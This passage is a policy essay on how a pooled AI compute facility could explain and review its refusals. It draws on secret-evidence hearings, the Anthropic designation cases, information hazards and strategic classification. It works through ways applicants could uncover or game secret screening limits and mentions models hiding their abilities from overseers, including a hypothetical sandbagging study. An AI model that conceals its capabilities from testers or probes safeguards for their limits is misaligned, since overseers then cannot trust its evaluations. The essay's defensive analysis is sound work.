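The government replied that advocates could always apply to the judge, and that the restriction existed because even an innocent question might tell a suspect what the intelligence services knew. It added that special advocates had won some cases. It mainly argued that the usual alternative was worse, because under the older rules a judge who accepted that evidence was too sensitive to disclose excluded it, so neither side could use it. The government said it had been forced to settle claims by former Guantánamo Bay detainees because it could not defend itself without secret evidence. Parliament largely accepted this and extended closed hearings to civil cases in 2013.

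The government's argument is strongest where the secret evidence is central and the person would otherwise have no hearing on it. It does not justify letting officials who are fighting the case vet the advocate's questions. A compute facility could have a security-cleared scientist who took no part in the refusal vet them instead. The advocate could then ask the university which virus strain it had used, and the facility's lawyers would not learn of the question in advance.

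The shortage of witnesses would matter even more in a scientific dispute. In the virus example, the advocate would need a security-cleared biologist from outside the facility, and the facility would have to pay for one.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Department of War formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut the company out of defence contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its AI model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The department acted under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts have disagreed about how much process the company was due.

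In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) decided one of the cases in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic knew that the government disliked its contract terms, but it had no chance to respond before the government barred it, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. The government's written analysis was a four-page memorandum, mostly about the danger that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. The judge concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the memorandum's mistake if the department had shown it the document first.

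The government argued that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration afterwards. The court answered that the government may act first only if it shows a specific need for urgency, such as the risk that a terrorist group will move its money before a freeze. A general appeal to national security was not enough. Secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either, since the government had filed its entire record in public.

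The judge relied on a ruling from the same month to decide whether Anthropic had an interest that due process protects. That ruling concerned Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit held that a damaging official label, combined with losing the right to be considered for government contracts, was enough for due process to apply. This could help a compute applicant that has no property at stake. A facility's refusal of one job would probably not meet the test, but publicly declaring a laboratory a security risk and barring it from applying again might.

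The California court also found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It accepted that judges owe the government deference on security, but it compared the government's claims with its conduct. Days before the designation, the Secretary of War threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. Immediately after the designation, the department was still negotiating a contract with the company. A compute reviewer could make the same comparison without seeing secret evidence, for example by checking whether a state that called a laboratory dangerous had recently tried to hire it.

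The D.C. Circuit heard the other case and was far more deferential. In April, the judges refused to suspend the designation after weighing financial harm to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, they upheld it by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority found the immediate exclusion on urgent security grounds lawful (Morse, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). On retaliation, the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) contradicts the California court's view, attributing the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms rather than its speech. Judge Henderson, who had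 written *Ralls* twelve years earlier, dissented.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the Secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to a rehearing. How much urgency excuses a missing notice is not yet settled in American law.

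A compute treaty could settle in advance whether the facility must hear an applicant before acting against them. The facility might need to stop a running job immediately if the model began to show dangerous abilities, and hear the applicant afterwards. Refusing a job that has not started would rarely be as urgent.

### Immunity from national courts

All these rulings came from courts that had power over the government in question. A pooled compute facility set up by treaty would probably have the usual immunity of an international organisation, so national courts would have to dismiss claims against it unless it agreed to be sued. States grant this immunity in the founding treaty or in an agreement with the host country, so that no single member can use its own courts to control a shared body. The case for immunity is strong here, because a facility that had to obey every member's courts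 could receive contradictory orders about the same training run.

Immunity can also leave people with no way to pursue a claim. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), two men who had worked for years at the European Space Agency in Darmstadt wanted German courts to recognise them as its employees. The German courts held that the agency was immune. The European Court of Human Rights agreed, but said it mattered whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. It found that they did, because they could have gone to the agency's own appeals board.

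Some national courts have treated this as a condition of immunity. In 2009 Belgium's highest court let a former employee's claim against the Western European Union, a defence organisation, go ahead despite its immunity, because its internal appeals board was not independent enough. On that reasoning, a good appeal process would help keep a compute facility out of court, so the facility would have a selfish motive for creating one. An appeal decided by the head of the agency, as at BIS, might not be independent enough.

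But the condition is far from universal. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights held that the United Nations was immune from a suit by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica, even though they had no other way to pursue their claims. An American appeals court reached a similar result in 2016 in a suit by Haitians over a cholera epidemic that UN peacekeepers had brought to the country. The court dismissed the case even though the UN had promised by treaty to provide a way of settling private claims and had not provided one for them.

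American law may give applicants another way to sue. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that international organisations covered by the main immunity statute have only the limited immunity of foreign governments, which does not extend to some commercial activities. Indian fishermen and farmers had brought the case against the World Bank Group's private investment arm over a coal plant it financed. They later lost because an appeals court decided that their claim was essentially about events in India. A facility that sold computing time might be acting commercially, but a court could easily treat a refusal on safety grounds as regulation.

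A court willing to hear the university's case might still be unable to decide it, because treaties commonly protect an organisation's archives as well as its money and buildings. Even if a judge set aside the facility's immunity from suit, the judge might not be able to order it to hand over the screening file. Without that file, there would be nothing to summarise in a gist or show to a special advocate.

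## What a statement of reasons reveals about dangerous workloads

A court or review body that obtained the screening file would still have to decide how much of it the university could read. In the virus example, the screeners fear that explaining their refusal would help someone make a weapon. That fear is reasonable for some of the file, but other parts may be secret for different reasons, or for no good reason. A facility that treats every part alike will disclose either too much or almost nothing.

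### Four kinds of secret

Some of the information in the file may itself be dangerous. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea from which a skilled person could work out the details. Redaction and confidentiality agreements give little protection against this risk, so a facility should show the information only to those who need it to judge the case: its own screeners and one or two security-cleared scientists working for the review body. They could read it at the facility and take no notes away. Everyone else, including the lawyers, could work from the scientists' written conclusion about what the model might be able to do and how sure they are. The university's biologists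 may already know the dangerous fact, in which case withholding it from them protects nothing, but a letter stating it could still reach someone else.

Screeners refuse applications based on limits, tests, and combinations of data and computing power. Knowing these details would not help anyone make a weapon, but it could help someone disguise a harmful project. The review body and any special advocate can safely read the details in full, while applicants see the general rule without the exact limit or test. Once the facility replaces a test, it can usually publish the old one, unless the new test has the same weakness.

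States supply the intelligence about applicants, and they usually worry about exposing their sources. A reviewer whom the supplying state trusts can read the report, and the applicant can often receive a gist of it. The gist needs careful wording. For example, if only three people attended a meeting, mentioning it suggests that one of them is an informant.

The file may also describe other applicants' unpublished code or results. Disclosing these could create what Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard, in which a rival obtains a firm's ideas and weakens its position. Such secrets are the easiest kind to handle, because a confidentiality agreement with an outside lawyer or independent expert gives reasonable protection against commercial harm. The university would seldom need the details anyway. To test whether it was really refused because the booking calendar was full, it needs only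 a list of similar jobs, with names removed, showing when each applicant applied, how many hours they wanted and what the facility decided.

One file will often contain all four kinds of secret. If the screeners mark the whole file as hazardous because of one paragraph about viruses, they also hide the booking records. They should mark each passage with the kind of secret it contains, so that the review body can challenge the label and release the rest.

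### Why explain a refusal

The university knows its own project better than those who screen it. The screeners may have overlooked a step that removes the worrying records before training, much as the Pentagon misunderstood Anthropic's access to its own model. An applicant who receives no reasons has to guess which mistake to correct.

A written reason is also harder to change later. If the facility tells the university that it has no free hours, the university can ask for the booking records. If those show spare capacity, the facility will look bad if it then switches to a safety argument. A letter that cites only "programme considerations" makes no specific claim that records could contradict.

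Honest applicants can also use the reasons for a denial to redesign their work. Without an explanation, they may drop the wrong dataset and apply again, which wastes their time and the screeners'.

Companies that make DNA to order have a working system that explains some refusals and withholds the reasons for others. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, free software that checks orders against a list of hazards. The company's computer breaks an order into short pieces and scrambles each one with the help of several separate servers. None of these servers can read the order, and none holds the complete key. A database then compares the scrambled pieces with a scrambled version of the hazard list and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". If the order matches a publicly known hazard, the customer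 can see which part matched. Scientists can also add newly discovered threats without publishing them, and the system does not show customers matches with these threats.

The database also issues a signed, dated record of which version of the list it used. A compute facility could do the same for its screening rules, so that a review body could confirm that the university and its competitors were screened under the same version. The rest of the design would be harder to copy, because SecureDNA looks for exact matches with known sequences and their predicted variants, whereas a compute screener has to forecast what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do.

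### How reasons can help a dishonest applicant

Bostrom points out that information can be risky even when it is already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has many possible methods to search through, and an expert warning about one of them shortens the search. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. A facility would create this hazard if it wrote to an applicant that one of six datasets was the dangerous one, even if all six were already public.

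A refusal without reasons can also reveal that a workload is dangerous. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Similarly, an applicant who proposes an unusual method and is abruptly refused without explanation might conclude that experts expected it to work. Bostrom does not estimate how often these hazards outweigh the benefits of openness, so his catalogue of them is not enough to decide how much a particular refusal letter should say.

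Research on strategic classification studies how people change their behaviour once they know how someone will judge them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that children from homes with many books tend to do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with unread books. The paper models this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a rule and a "Contestant" then decides whether changing their details is worthwhile.

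The Jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose children from homes with at least 100 books do well, and parents will pay for at most 40 extra books to get a child admitted. A school that requires 140 will admit the right children, because a family with 100 books will buy the other 40 and a family with 90 will not buy 50. But some families with suitable children will have to buy books they don't want. A compute facility could similarly set its published limit below the level it considers dangerous, to allow for applicants who understate what their jobs can do. It would also turn away some harmless jobs from honest applicants.

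Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to design such a rule when the cost of gaming it has a simple structure, as the price of books does. For general costs, they proved that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. They call secrecy "not a robust solution" because a rule may leak and outsiders can often infer it from decisions, but they accept that some decisions may be accurate only if the rule stays secret.

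Explanations make that kind of inference much faster. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied a common type of explanation, the gradient, which measures how much a model's score would change if each input changed slightly. Suppose a screening score is three times one feature of a job plus twice another. The gradient is then 3 and 2, so one explanation reveals the whole formula used to score every applicant. More complicated models require more explanations. In an experiment with a network that recognises handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 explanations, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers.

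An offer to approve a slightly different job can reveal just as much. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) considers a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a limit. Such a rule separates approved jobs from refused ones with a flat boundary. If the decision-maker tells a refused applicant the nearest job it would have approved, measured in a straight line, the line between the two jobs meets the boundary at a right angle. That one answer therefore gives the boundary's position and tilt, which together define the whole rule. With some other distance measures, recovering the rule can take up to one more answer than there are features.

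These results apply to formulas and trained models that answer consistently. Human screeners give their reasons in words rather than gradients, and two screeners may disagree, so their refusal letters would reveal less. The results are most relevant if a facility automates its first round of screening, as it might well do to handle many applications.

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model or uncover private data. They found that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works. In several studies, the attacker used a shared or stolen explanation that was written for somebody else. A facility therefore has to consider who else might read a letter, as well as whether it trusts the applicant. Some attacks work even when the model's owner releases no explanations, because the attacker can reconstruct them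 from ordinary decisions.

### Ten answers and 1,024 settings

Suppose a facility scores every job and refuses any job above a hidden, fixed limit, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 1,024. If an applicant submits a job that scores 513, approval leaves the 512 possible limits from 513 up, and refusal leaves the 512 below. Each further job can halve the range again, so after *k* well-chosen jobs, 1,024 ÷ 2ᵏ possible limits remain. After ten jobs only one remains, so the applicant knows the exact limit even though the facility has given no reasons.

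Making the limit more precise would hardly help. With just over a million possible settings, the applicant would need only twenty answers.

An unexpected refusal can reveal as much as several well-chosen answers. Suppose a modest job would be too dangerous under only 64 of the 1,024 settings. Approval is likely and rules out just those 64, while a refusal rules out the other 960, as much as four answers that each halve the possibilities. A bare refusal therefore reveals the most when it surprises the applicant, which is also when an honest applicant most needs an explanation.

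The most direct defence is to cap the number of answers. Three decisions would leave at least 128 possible settings in the worst case for the applicant, and the facility could change the limit before anyone learned much more. Deciding applications in rounds would also help, because nobody could use one answer to choose the next job in the same round. Ten jobs submitted together can divide the settings into only eleven ranges of about 93 each. SecureDNA recommends limiting how many queries each DNA synthesiser can make, since enough queries could reveal a secret hazard list.

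A limit on applications works only if it covers every answer an applicant can get, including informal advice from staff before an application and a ruling on the merits after an appeal. Both reveal as much as a formal decision. Several laboratories might also get around the limit by comparing the letters they receive. A facility could count related applicants together, but this would sometimes penalise laboratories that had never cooperated.

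Repeat applications are often legitimate, and under most supercomputing programmes they are a refused researcher's main remedy. A capped facility could allow unlimited repeat applications for jobs it rejected because of weak science or a shortage of hours, and restrict them only after a refusal based on danger. Even then, it should let an applicant return with a real redesign, such as one that removes an entire dataset. Resubmitting the same job with a slightly lower score looks more like an attempt to find the limit.

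The example is much simpler than real screening. Screeners consider many features at once, and an applicant couldn't freely choose a score without knowing how they calculate it. Ten consecutive answers would also take two and a half years if each decision took three months. But the example shows that a facility can't keep a fixed rule secret just by leaving the reasons out of its letters.

### One refusal, four letters

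Suppose the facility has decided that fine-tuning on the university's virus data is too dangerous. It could write any of these invented letters:

1. **Outcome only.** "We have refused workload 417. You may ask for a review within 60 days."
2. **Rule named.** "We have refused workload 417 under Rule 12, which covers models that could help someone make a biological weapon. You may ask for a review within 60 days."
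3. **Gist.** "We have refused workload 417 under Rule 12. We believe that your third dataset could give the finished model an ability covered by that rule. We do not doubt your team's purpose. We will reconsider if you remove the dataset or agree that the model will stay on our machines. You may ask for a review within 60 days."
4. **Full technical grounds.** The third letter, with an annex that identifies the records in question, the ability they could produce, the experiment behind that conclusion and the score at which the facility refuses a job.

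| Letter | What the university could answer | What a dishonest reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Little beyond an obvious procedural mistake, unless it guesses the objection | That this job failed for some reason |
| Rule named | Whether the rule applies, for example because the data contain only plant viruses | That the screeners saw a weapons risk in the project |
| Gist | What the third dataset contains, and whether the proposed safeguards are acceptable or necessary | Which part of the project matters most, and what might satisfy the screeners |
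| Full technical grounds | Every step of the screeners' reasoning | The dangerous ability, how to produce it and where the limit lies |

A letter that states only the outcome best protects the facility's secrets, but it also protects a dishonest facility. The university could not tell whether the screeners feared a weapon, disliked the science or wanted the hours for somebody else. A facility should name the rule in nearly every case, because doing so removes most of that uncertainty and reveals little. Anyone who sends virus data to a facility that screens for biological weapons already knows what the concern might be.

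Going from naming the rule to giving the gist is harder, because a dishonest applicant could learn from the gist which of several datasets to concentrate on. Oksuz and colleagues suggest measuring the risk of an explanation by comparing what an attacker could do with and without it, all else being equal. A cleared scientist could apply this test to a draft letter by asking what the gist would let a reader do that they could not already do with the application and a bare refusal. Identifying the third dataset adds almost nothing if it is the only one about viruses, but it could add a great deal if all six look equally harmless. In that case, the facility should send the second letter and let a special advocate see the gist.

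The offer to reconsider also needs care. If a facility always proposed the smallest change that would make a job acceptable, it would be giving the kind of answer that Otto and colleagues found most revealing. Adding a safety margin might not help much, because they show that under a simple rule, an answer with a known margin plus one ordinary decision can reveal as much as the exact answer alone. Giving every applicant the same short list of standard safeguards would reveal less, because the list would not depend on how close a job came to the limit.

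The review body's scientists should receive the full technical grounds in every appeal on the merits. The university could receive parts of them if the screeners' concern rests on published work or on the university's own results. In other cases, a letter disclosing the grounds would give someone seeking a weapon more help than the facility's approval might have.

### Publishing the criteria in advance

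A facility could avoid some disputes by publishing its criteria before anyone applies, as the technique whitelist in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do for training methods. Researchers could then design acceptable jobs from the start, and a review body could check a refusal against a rule that existed before the dispute.

Criteria are safest to publish when applicants cannot fake them, or can do so only at some risk. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) shows how checks can make a public criterion useful even though people have a reason to lie about it. In its example, a loan applicant loses 0.6 units by earning a real credential or 0.2 by misreporting their assets. Being caught leaves them 2 units worse off than being accepted. If the lender detects 5% of false reports, lying has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the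 applicant lies. At 40%, the expected loss rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. Any detection rate above 20% would be enough to make the credential the better option.

A compute facility can carry out such checks well because it can inspect the code and data on its own machines. But a person who wants a weapon has no honest alternative like the credential. Because acceptance is worth 1 unit in the same example, the facility would need a detection rate of 40% to deter such an applicant from misreporting their assets. It would also have to detect the lie before the model finished training and someone copied it. However, some checks will wrongly accuse honest people, and Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best amount of checking is just enough to deter lying.

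Publishing part of a rule may work better than publishing all or none of it. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a decision-maker that announces several possible rules and privately chooses one. For example, a company might tell job candidates that an interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, so they must prepare for both. In a simulation designed to show the effect, a fully public rule that accounted for gaming classified 88.4% of people correctly. Announcing two possible rules raised this to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. In general, neither full disclosure nor full secrecy gave the best results.

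Hiding only the exact limit had less effect. Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that this amounts to making it harder for applicants to change their details. It can discourage gaming, but it can't raise the highest accuracy the rule could reach if nobody gamed it. Their model also assumes that applicants change their details only if doing so guarantees success under every announced rule. A person seeking a weapon might gamble on one of three rules, especially if a failed application had no consequences.

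Keeping the current rule secret can even backfire. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who cannot see the current rule and adapt to a weighted average of earlier ones, as students might rely on past admission scores. The decision-maker can then make many more mistakes, because applicants respond to rules it no longer uses. In some cases the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when applicants give more weight to older rules. If γ is 0.9, the factor is ten. Because this is a worst-case bound and assumes that applicants know the earlier rules, it is stronger evidence about facilities that publish old criteria and hide new ones than about those that have never published any.

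Secrecy can also favor some applicants unfairly over others. A large laboratory that has submitted fifty jobs, or hired a former screener, will know far more about an unpublished rule than a university applying for the first time. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) examines how such gaps affect fairness. It distinguishes people who take an incomplete signal about a rule at face value from those who combine it with what they already believe. A facility could reduce the gap by giving every applicant the same guidance and publishing its staff's answers to general questions.

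The facility should probably publish narrow categories of dangerous work, the safeguards it accepts and the evidence it expects, but keep exact limits and tests secret where applicants could exploit them.

### Disclosing later, or only in total

Some information becomes safer to disclose after the facility has fixed the weakness it would expose. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes a project that began in late 2023, when researchers found that AI protein-design tools could defeat the screening used by DNA synthesis companies. They spent ten months working confidentially on the problem with those companies and others. They published their findings in October 2025, after the companies had widely adopted the fixes.

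Even then, the researchers withheld the sensitive data and code from publication. A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds them in several tiers. Scientists who want access must first give their identity, employer and purpose to an expert committee and sign an agreement. The material can be released when the risk falls, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme. A compute facility could hold old screening files in the same way and let independent researchers study whether its refusals were justified.

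Someone would still have to decide what belonged in each tier. According to slides from Twist Bioscience, a DNA synthesis company, people who reviewed the research before publication disagreed widely about what counted as an information hazard, and the least risk-tolerant reviewers often have an outsized influence. In a compute facility, one cautious screener could end up deciding how much every applicant learned. A better rule would let a screener object to a disclosure but require the review body's scientists to confirm the danger, record their reasons and revisit the decision after a fixed period.

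Delayed disclosure would usually come too late to help the original applicant, but it could help later ones. Screeners might also take more care with their reasoning if they knew that outsiders would eventually read it. Hazardous knowledge may never become safe to release, so a promise to publish everything after five years would be a mistake.

A facility could also report its refusals only as totals, such as the number on each ground, the share from each member state and the share reversed on appeal. These figures might show that laboratories in one country received far more refusals for danger than laboratories elsewhere doing similar work, or that "no free hours" became a common explanation in months when the machines were half empty. The university could not use them to work out how to answer its own refusal.

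Totals reveal more when they are small. If a quarterly report listed one refused biology project from a country with one virus laboratory, readers would know whose it was. Combining several quarters or merging categories would help, although a facility with few applicants might then have almost nothing left to publish.

Totals also cannot show whether individual refusals were right, so somebody has to check a sample of them. Baum and colleagues did this for SecureDNA by running it on anonymised orders that companies in the United States, Europe and China had filled for more than 150,000 genes and short strands of DNA. The system would have denied 0.41% of the genes. They checked the matches for false alarms and found that every gene it would have denied was closely related to the hazard it matched. A compute facility's review body could examine past refusals in a similar way and publish how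 many it considered wrong, without publishing the refusals themselves. Its conclusions would be less certain, because nobody can look up what a model that never ran could have done.

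## The cases compared and applied to two refusals

A review body for a pooled compute facility would need to be independent, see the evidence behind a refusal, and be able to change the result. Existing procedures rarely meet all three requirements.

| Procedure | Who may file | Grounds | What the reviewer sees | Reasons given | Force of the result | If nobody acts or agrees | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
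| Draft AI treaty, Article XI | Member states | Any concern about how the treaty is working | Everything the Technical Body holds | A "clarification" from the other state | The two-member Council decides, with no stated power to order an approval | Refusal stands | 5 days for the clarification, then no limit |
| Green Climate Fund | Developing countries | The Fund did not follow its own policy | All Fund records except some personal data | "Reasons, if any" | Recommendation | Refusal stands | 185 days to reach the Board; at least 335 for Oman |
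| ACCESS computing time | Researchers with reduced awards or requests for more information | The reviews were incorrect or unfair | The proposal, which cannot be confidential | The reviews | Staff may raise the award | Award stays the same | 2 weeks for the reviewers to respond |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more people affected by a project | The Bank broke its policies and caused harm | All relevant Bank records | Findings, then the full report | Management writes an action plan for the Board to approve | Project continues | About 13 months without mediation |
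| UN Ombudsperson | Anyone on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list | No reasonable and credible basis for the listing today | Whatever governments share | Redacted report after the decision | Recommendation, very rarely resisted | Name comes off if the Ombudsperson recommended it | 12½ to 14 months |
| WTO panel | Member governments | Breach of a trade agreement | Whatever governments submit | Published report | Binding once adopted | Ruling takes effect unless someone appeals | About 29 months with appeal and compliance |
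| US export licence appeal | The exporter, and perhaps others directly affected | The decision was wrong | The agency's whole file | "Specific considerations", as far as security allows | Final within the government | Denial stands | No fixed limit |
| British closed hearing | The person affected | Depends on the case | All the closed evidence, which a special advocate also sees | Open judgment, with a gist in some cases | Binding | Decision stands until the judge rules | No fixed limit |

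Only the British judge meets all three conditions. The American Under Secretary and the draft treaty's Council also see everything, but they run the systems whose refusals they review. Scher and colleagues would require the Technical Body to pass all its information to the United States and China unfiltered, so those two governments would see far more of a file than the applicant's own government would. The Green Climate Fund's Mechanism and the World Bank's Panel can read nearly all of their institutions' records but cannot change a decision. The UN Ombudsperson's recommendations work almost like rulings, but they depend on whatever evidence governments choose to share.

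ACCESS is by far the fastest and the only one that accepts no confidential work. If the final decision-makers fail to agree, the applicant wins only at the UN and, if nobody appeals, at the WTO. Everywhere else, doing nothing leaves the original decision in place, so officials who want to avoid a dispute have little reason to hurry.

Small administrative rules can matter as much as anything in the table. Under the Green Climate Fund's procedures, the head of the Mechanism must clear every report with the Board's two co-chairs before the other Board members receive it. A compute facility's reviewers should be able to send their reports to all the member states at the same time, so that no one can delay or soften a finding.

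### How much process a refusal deserves

Every extra step takes time and money, so a facility needs a way to decide how much process to provide. U.S. courts often use a three-part test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976).

Eldridge was a disabled worker who had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency wrote that his disability seemed to have ended, gave its reasons and invited him to reply. He disputed part of its account by letter, but his payments stopped that summer. He could still have had a full hearing, but decisions from such hearings came more than a year after payments stopped. Eldridge argued that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped, as the court had required for people on welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

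The court weighed the interest at stake, the risk of error and the likely value of more process, and the burden on the public. It ruled against Eldridge on all three. A worker who eventually won would receive all missed payments, and the benefit did not depend on being poor. Doctors' reports usually settled the medical question, and the agency let a worker's representative read the file and respond before the payments stopped. Hearings for everyone would be expensive, because most people would ask for one if their payments continued in the meantime, and the government would rarely recover money it had paid by mistake.

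Justice Brennan dissented and called the majority's view of the worker's interest speculative. Back pay would not have made up for what Eldridge's family went through after the payments stopped. Their home went into foreclosure, their furniture was repossessed, and Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

A refused compute applicant has a better argument for more process than Eldridge had on the first two parts of the test. The facility could award replacement hours later, but they might be worth much less by then. Under a cap, the applicant could not get the hours elsewhere, whereas the court noted that Eldridge could turn to food stamps and other public aid. The risk of error is also higher, since no routine examination can establish what an untrained model will be able to do.

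The third part of the test fits compute much less well. A mistake in the worker's favour in *Mathews* cost the public some money, but wrongly approving a compute applicant could lead to deaths, and nobody could reliably recall the model afterwards. The test counts such harm among the public's interests but gives no guidance on how to weigh it. The court also said that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". This works when all mistakes do roughly the same amount of harm. If one approval in a thousand could do more harm than the others do good, the facility has to design its procedure around that exception.

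The possibility of a catastrophe is not enough to rule out all appeals. If it outweighed every applicant's interest, the facility would have to refuse every application, because screeners also make mistakes when they approve jobs. A facility that approves any jobs has accepted some risk, so whether it should allow appeals depends on whether they keep the risk within the limit it has accepted.

### The costs of both kinds of mistake

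This is an example, with invented numbers, of how to answer that question. Suppose a facility receives 1,000 applications, of which 40 are dangerous and 960 harmless. Screeners refuse 36 of the dangerous workloads and, by mistake, 96 of the harmless ones. All 132 refused applicants appeal, and the review body admits 72 harmless workloads and 2 dangerous ones.

Let *W* be the harm from wrongly refusing a harmless workload and *D* the harm from running a dangerous one. The review prevents 72*W* of harm and causes 2*D*, so it does more good than harm only if *D* is less than 36*W*. If the worst likely result is a model that writes slightly better scam emails, 36 lost research projects probably matter more, but they do not if the worst likely result is an epidemic.

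The screeners' approvals are much easier to justify. They admit 864 harmless workloads and 4 dangerous ones, which is worthwhile as long as *D* is less than 216*W* (assuming that running a harmless workload does as much good as wrongly refusing it does harm). A government that put *D* at 100*W* could therefore consistently support the facility and oppose this appeal process. That position is easier to defend than the claim that no risk is acceptable. The review body considers a riskier group of applications, and a workload that wins on appeal is nearly six times as likely to be dangerous (2 in 74) as one that the screeners approved (4 in 868).

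Small changes to the example move the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Calculation | Review pays if *D* is less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 ÷ 2 | 36*W* |
| Reviewers admit 4 dangerous workloads | 72 ÷ 4 | 18*W* |
| Each review costs a tenth of *W* | (72 − 13.2) ÷ 2 | 29*W* |
| Half the applicants with dangerous workloads do not appeal | 72 ÷ 1 | 72*W* |
| Only 4 of the 1,000 workloads are dangerous, with the same error rates | 74.7 ÷ 0.2 | 374*W* |
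| Supervision prevents half the harm | (72 × 0.8) ÷ (2 × 0.5) | 58*W* |
| Supervision prevents nine tenths of the harm | (72 × 0.8) ÷ (2 × 0.1) | 288*W* |

The last two rows assume that the review body approves the 74 workloads only for supervised runs. The finished models stay on the facility's machines and staff watch for dangerous abilities, which reduces the project's value to each harmless applicant by a fifth. Reduced runs have a similar effect, because a smaller model is less useful to the applicant but also less likely to do serious harm. The best argument for letting reviewers attach such conditions is that they make an appeal acceptable to governments that fear the danger much more.

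However, supervision probably prevents ordinary accidents more reliably than the worst outcomes. It would fail in the most dangerous cases, where a model can hide its abilities from the staff. If supervision prevents only the milder half of incidents, it prevents much less than half the harm.

The example also depends on who appeals. Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals correct mistakes with few resources because losing parties know something about whether the decision was wrong, and the higher tribunal hears only some cases. In the example, the reviewers would look at 132 applications instead of 1,000. But applicants may not know whether their workloads are dangerous. A biologist who had overlooked a hazard would appeal as confidently as one whose work was safe, and someone planning an attack would lose little by appealing.

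Reviewers should not treat an appeal as a sign of good faith either. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996) explains that the original model assumes judges infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. If a facility's reviewers started treating appeals as a sign of good faith, dishonest applicants would have another reason to file.

Appeals may improve the first decision as well as correct it. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal discourages bad decisions, and does so at no cost when decision-makers avoid appeals by deciding well. At a compute facility, though, refused applicants would appeal, but nobody would appeal on behalf of the people put at risk by the four dangerous approvals. Screeners who disliked being overruled could therefore approve doubtful workloads to avoid appeals. The facility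 could reduce this pressure by letting member states challenge approvals and having the review body check a random sample of them.

A facility could not get the real numbers from its own appeal statistics alone. In *Mathews*, the reversal rates that the parties gave the U.S. Supreme Court ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same system. The highest figure covered only people who had lost a first reconsideration and appealed again. As a share of all denials, the rate was 12.2%, and it dropped to 3.3% without the reversals made at the first reconsideration, which typically took two months. The court gave these figures limited weight, partly because workers could submit new evidence at any stage, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved new medical examinations. A facility should therefore record whether an applicant won because the screeners made a mistake or because the applicant changed the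 workload.

### Two refused applicants

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry in a small state with no large data centre wants to train a model on hospital records to predict outbreaks and the demand for beds. The job needs 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about six days on a thousand chips like the H100. The records include genetic sequences of viruses from patients, and the screeners fear that the model could learn which mutations help a virus escape immunity. A large member state has also told the facility in confidence that a military laboratory helped prepare the data. A company in that state sells a competing health model.

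The other applicant is a university researcher who wants to fine-tune a freely available model to hide its abilities during tests, then check whether current methods can detect this. The job needs 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a day and a half on the same chips. The screeners refuse because the finished model would be good at defeating the tests they rely on. The researcher's government voted for the rule behind the refusal and will not help.

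Even if the facility adopted carve-outs for both kinds of work, as Scher and colleagues suggest, the applicants would still need a way to contest an individual refusal.

### Filing the appeals

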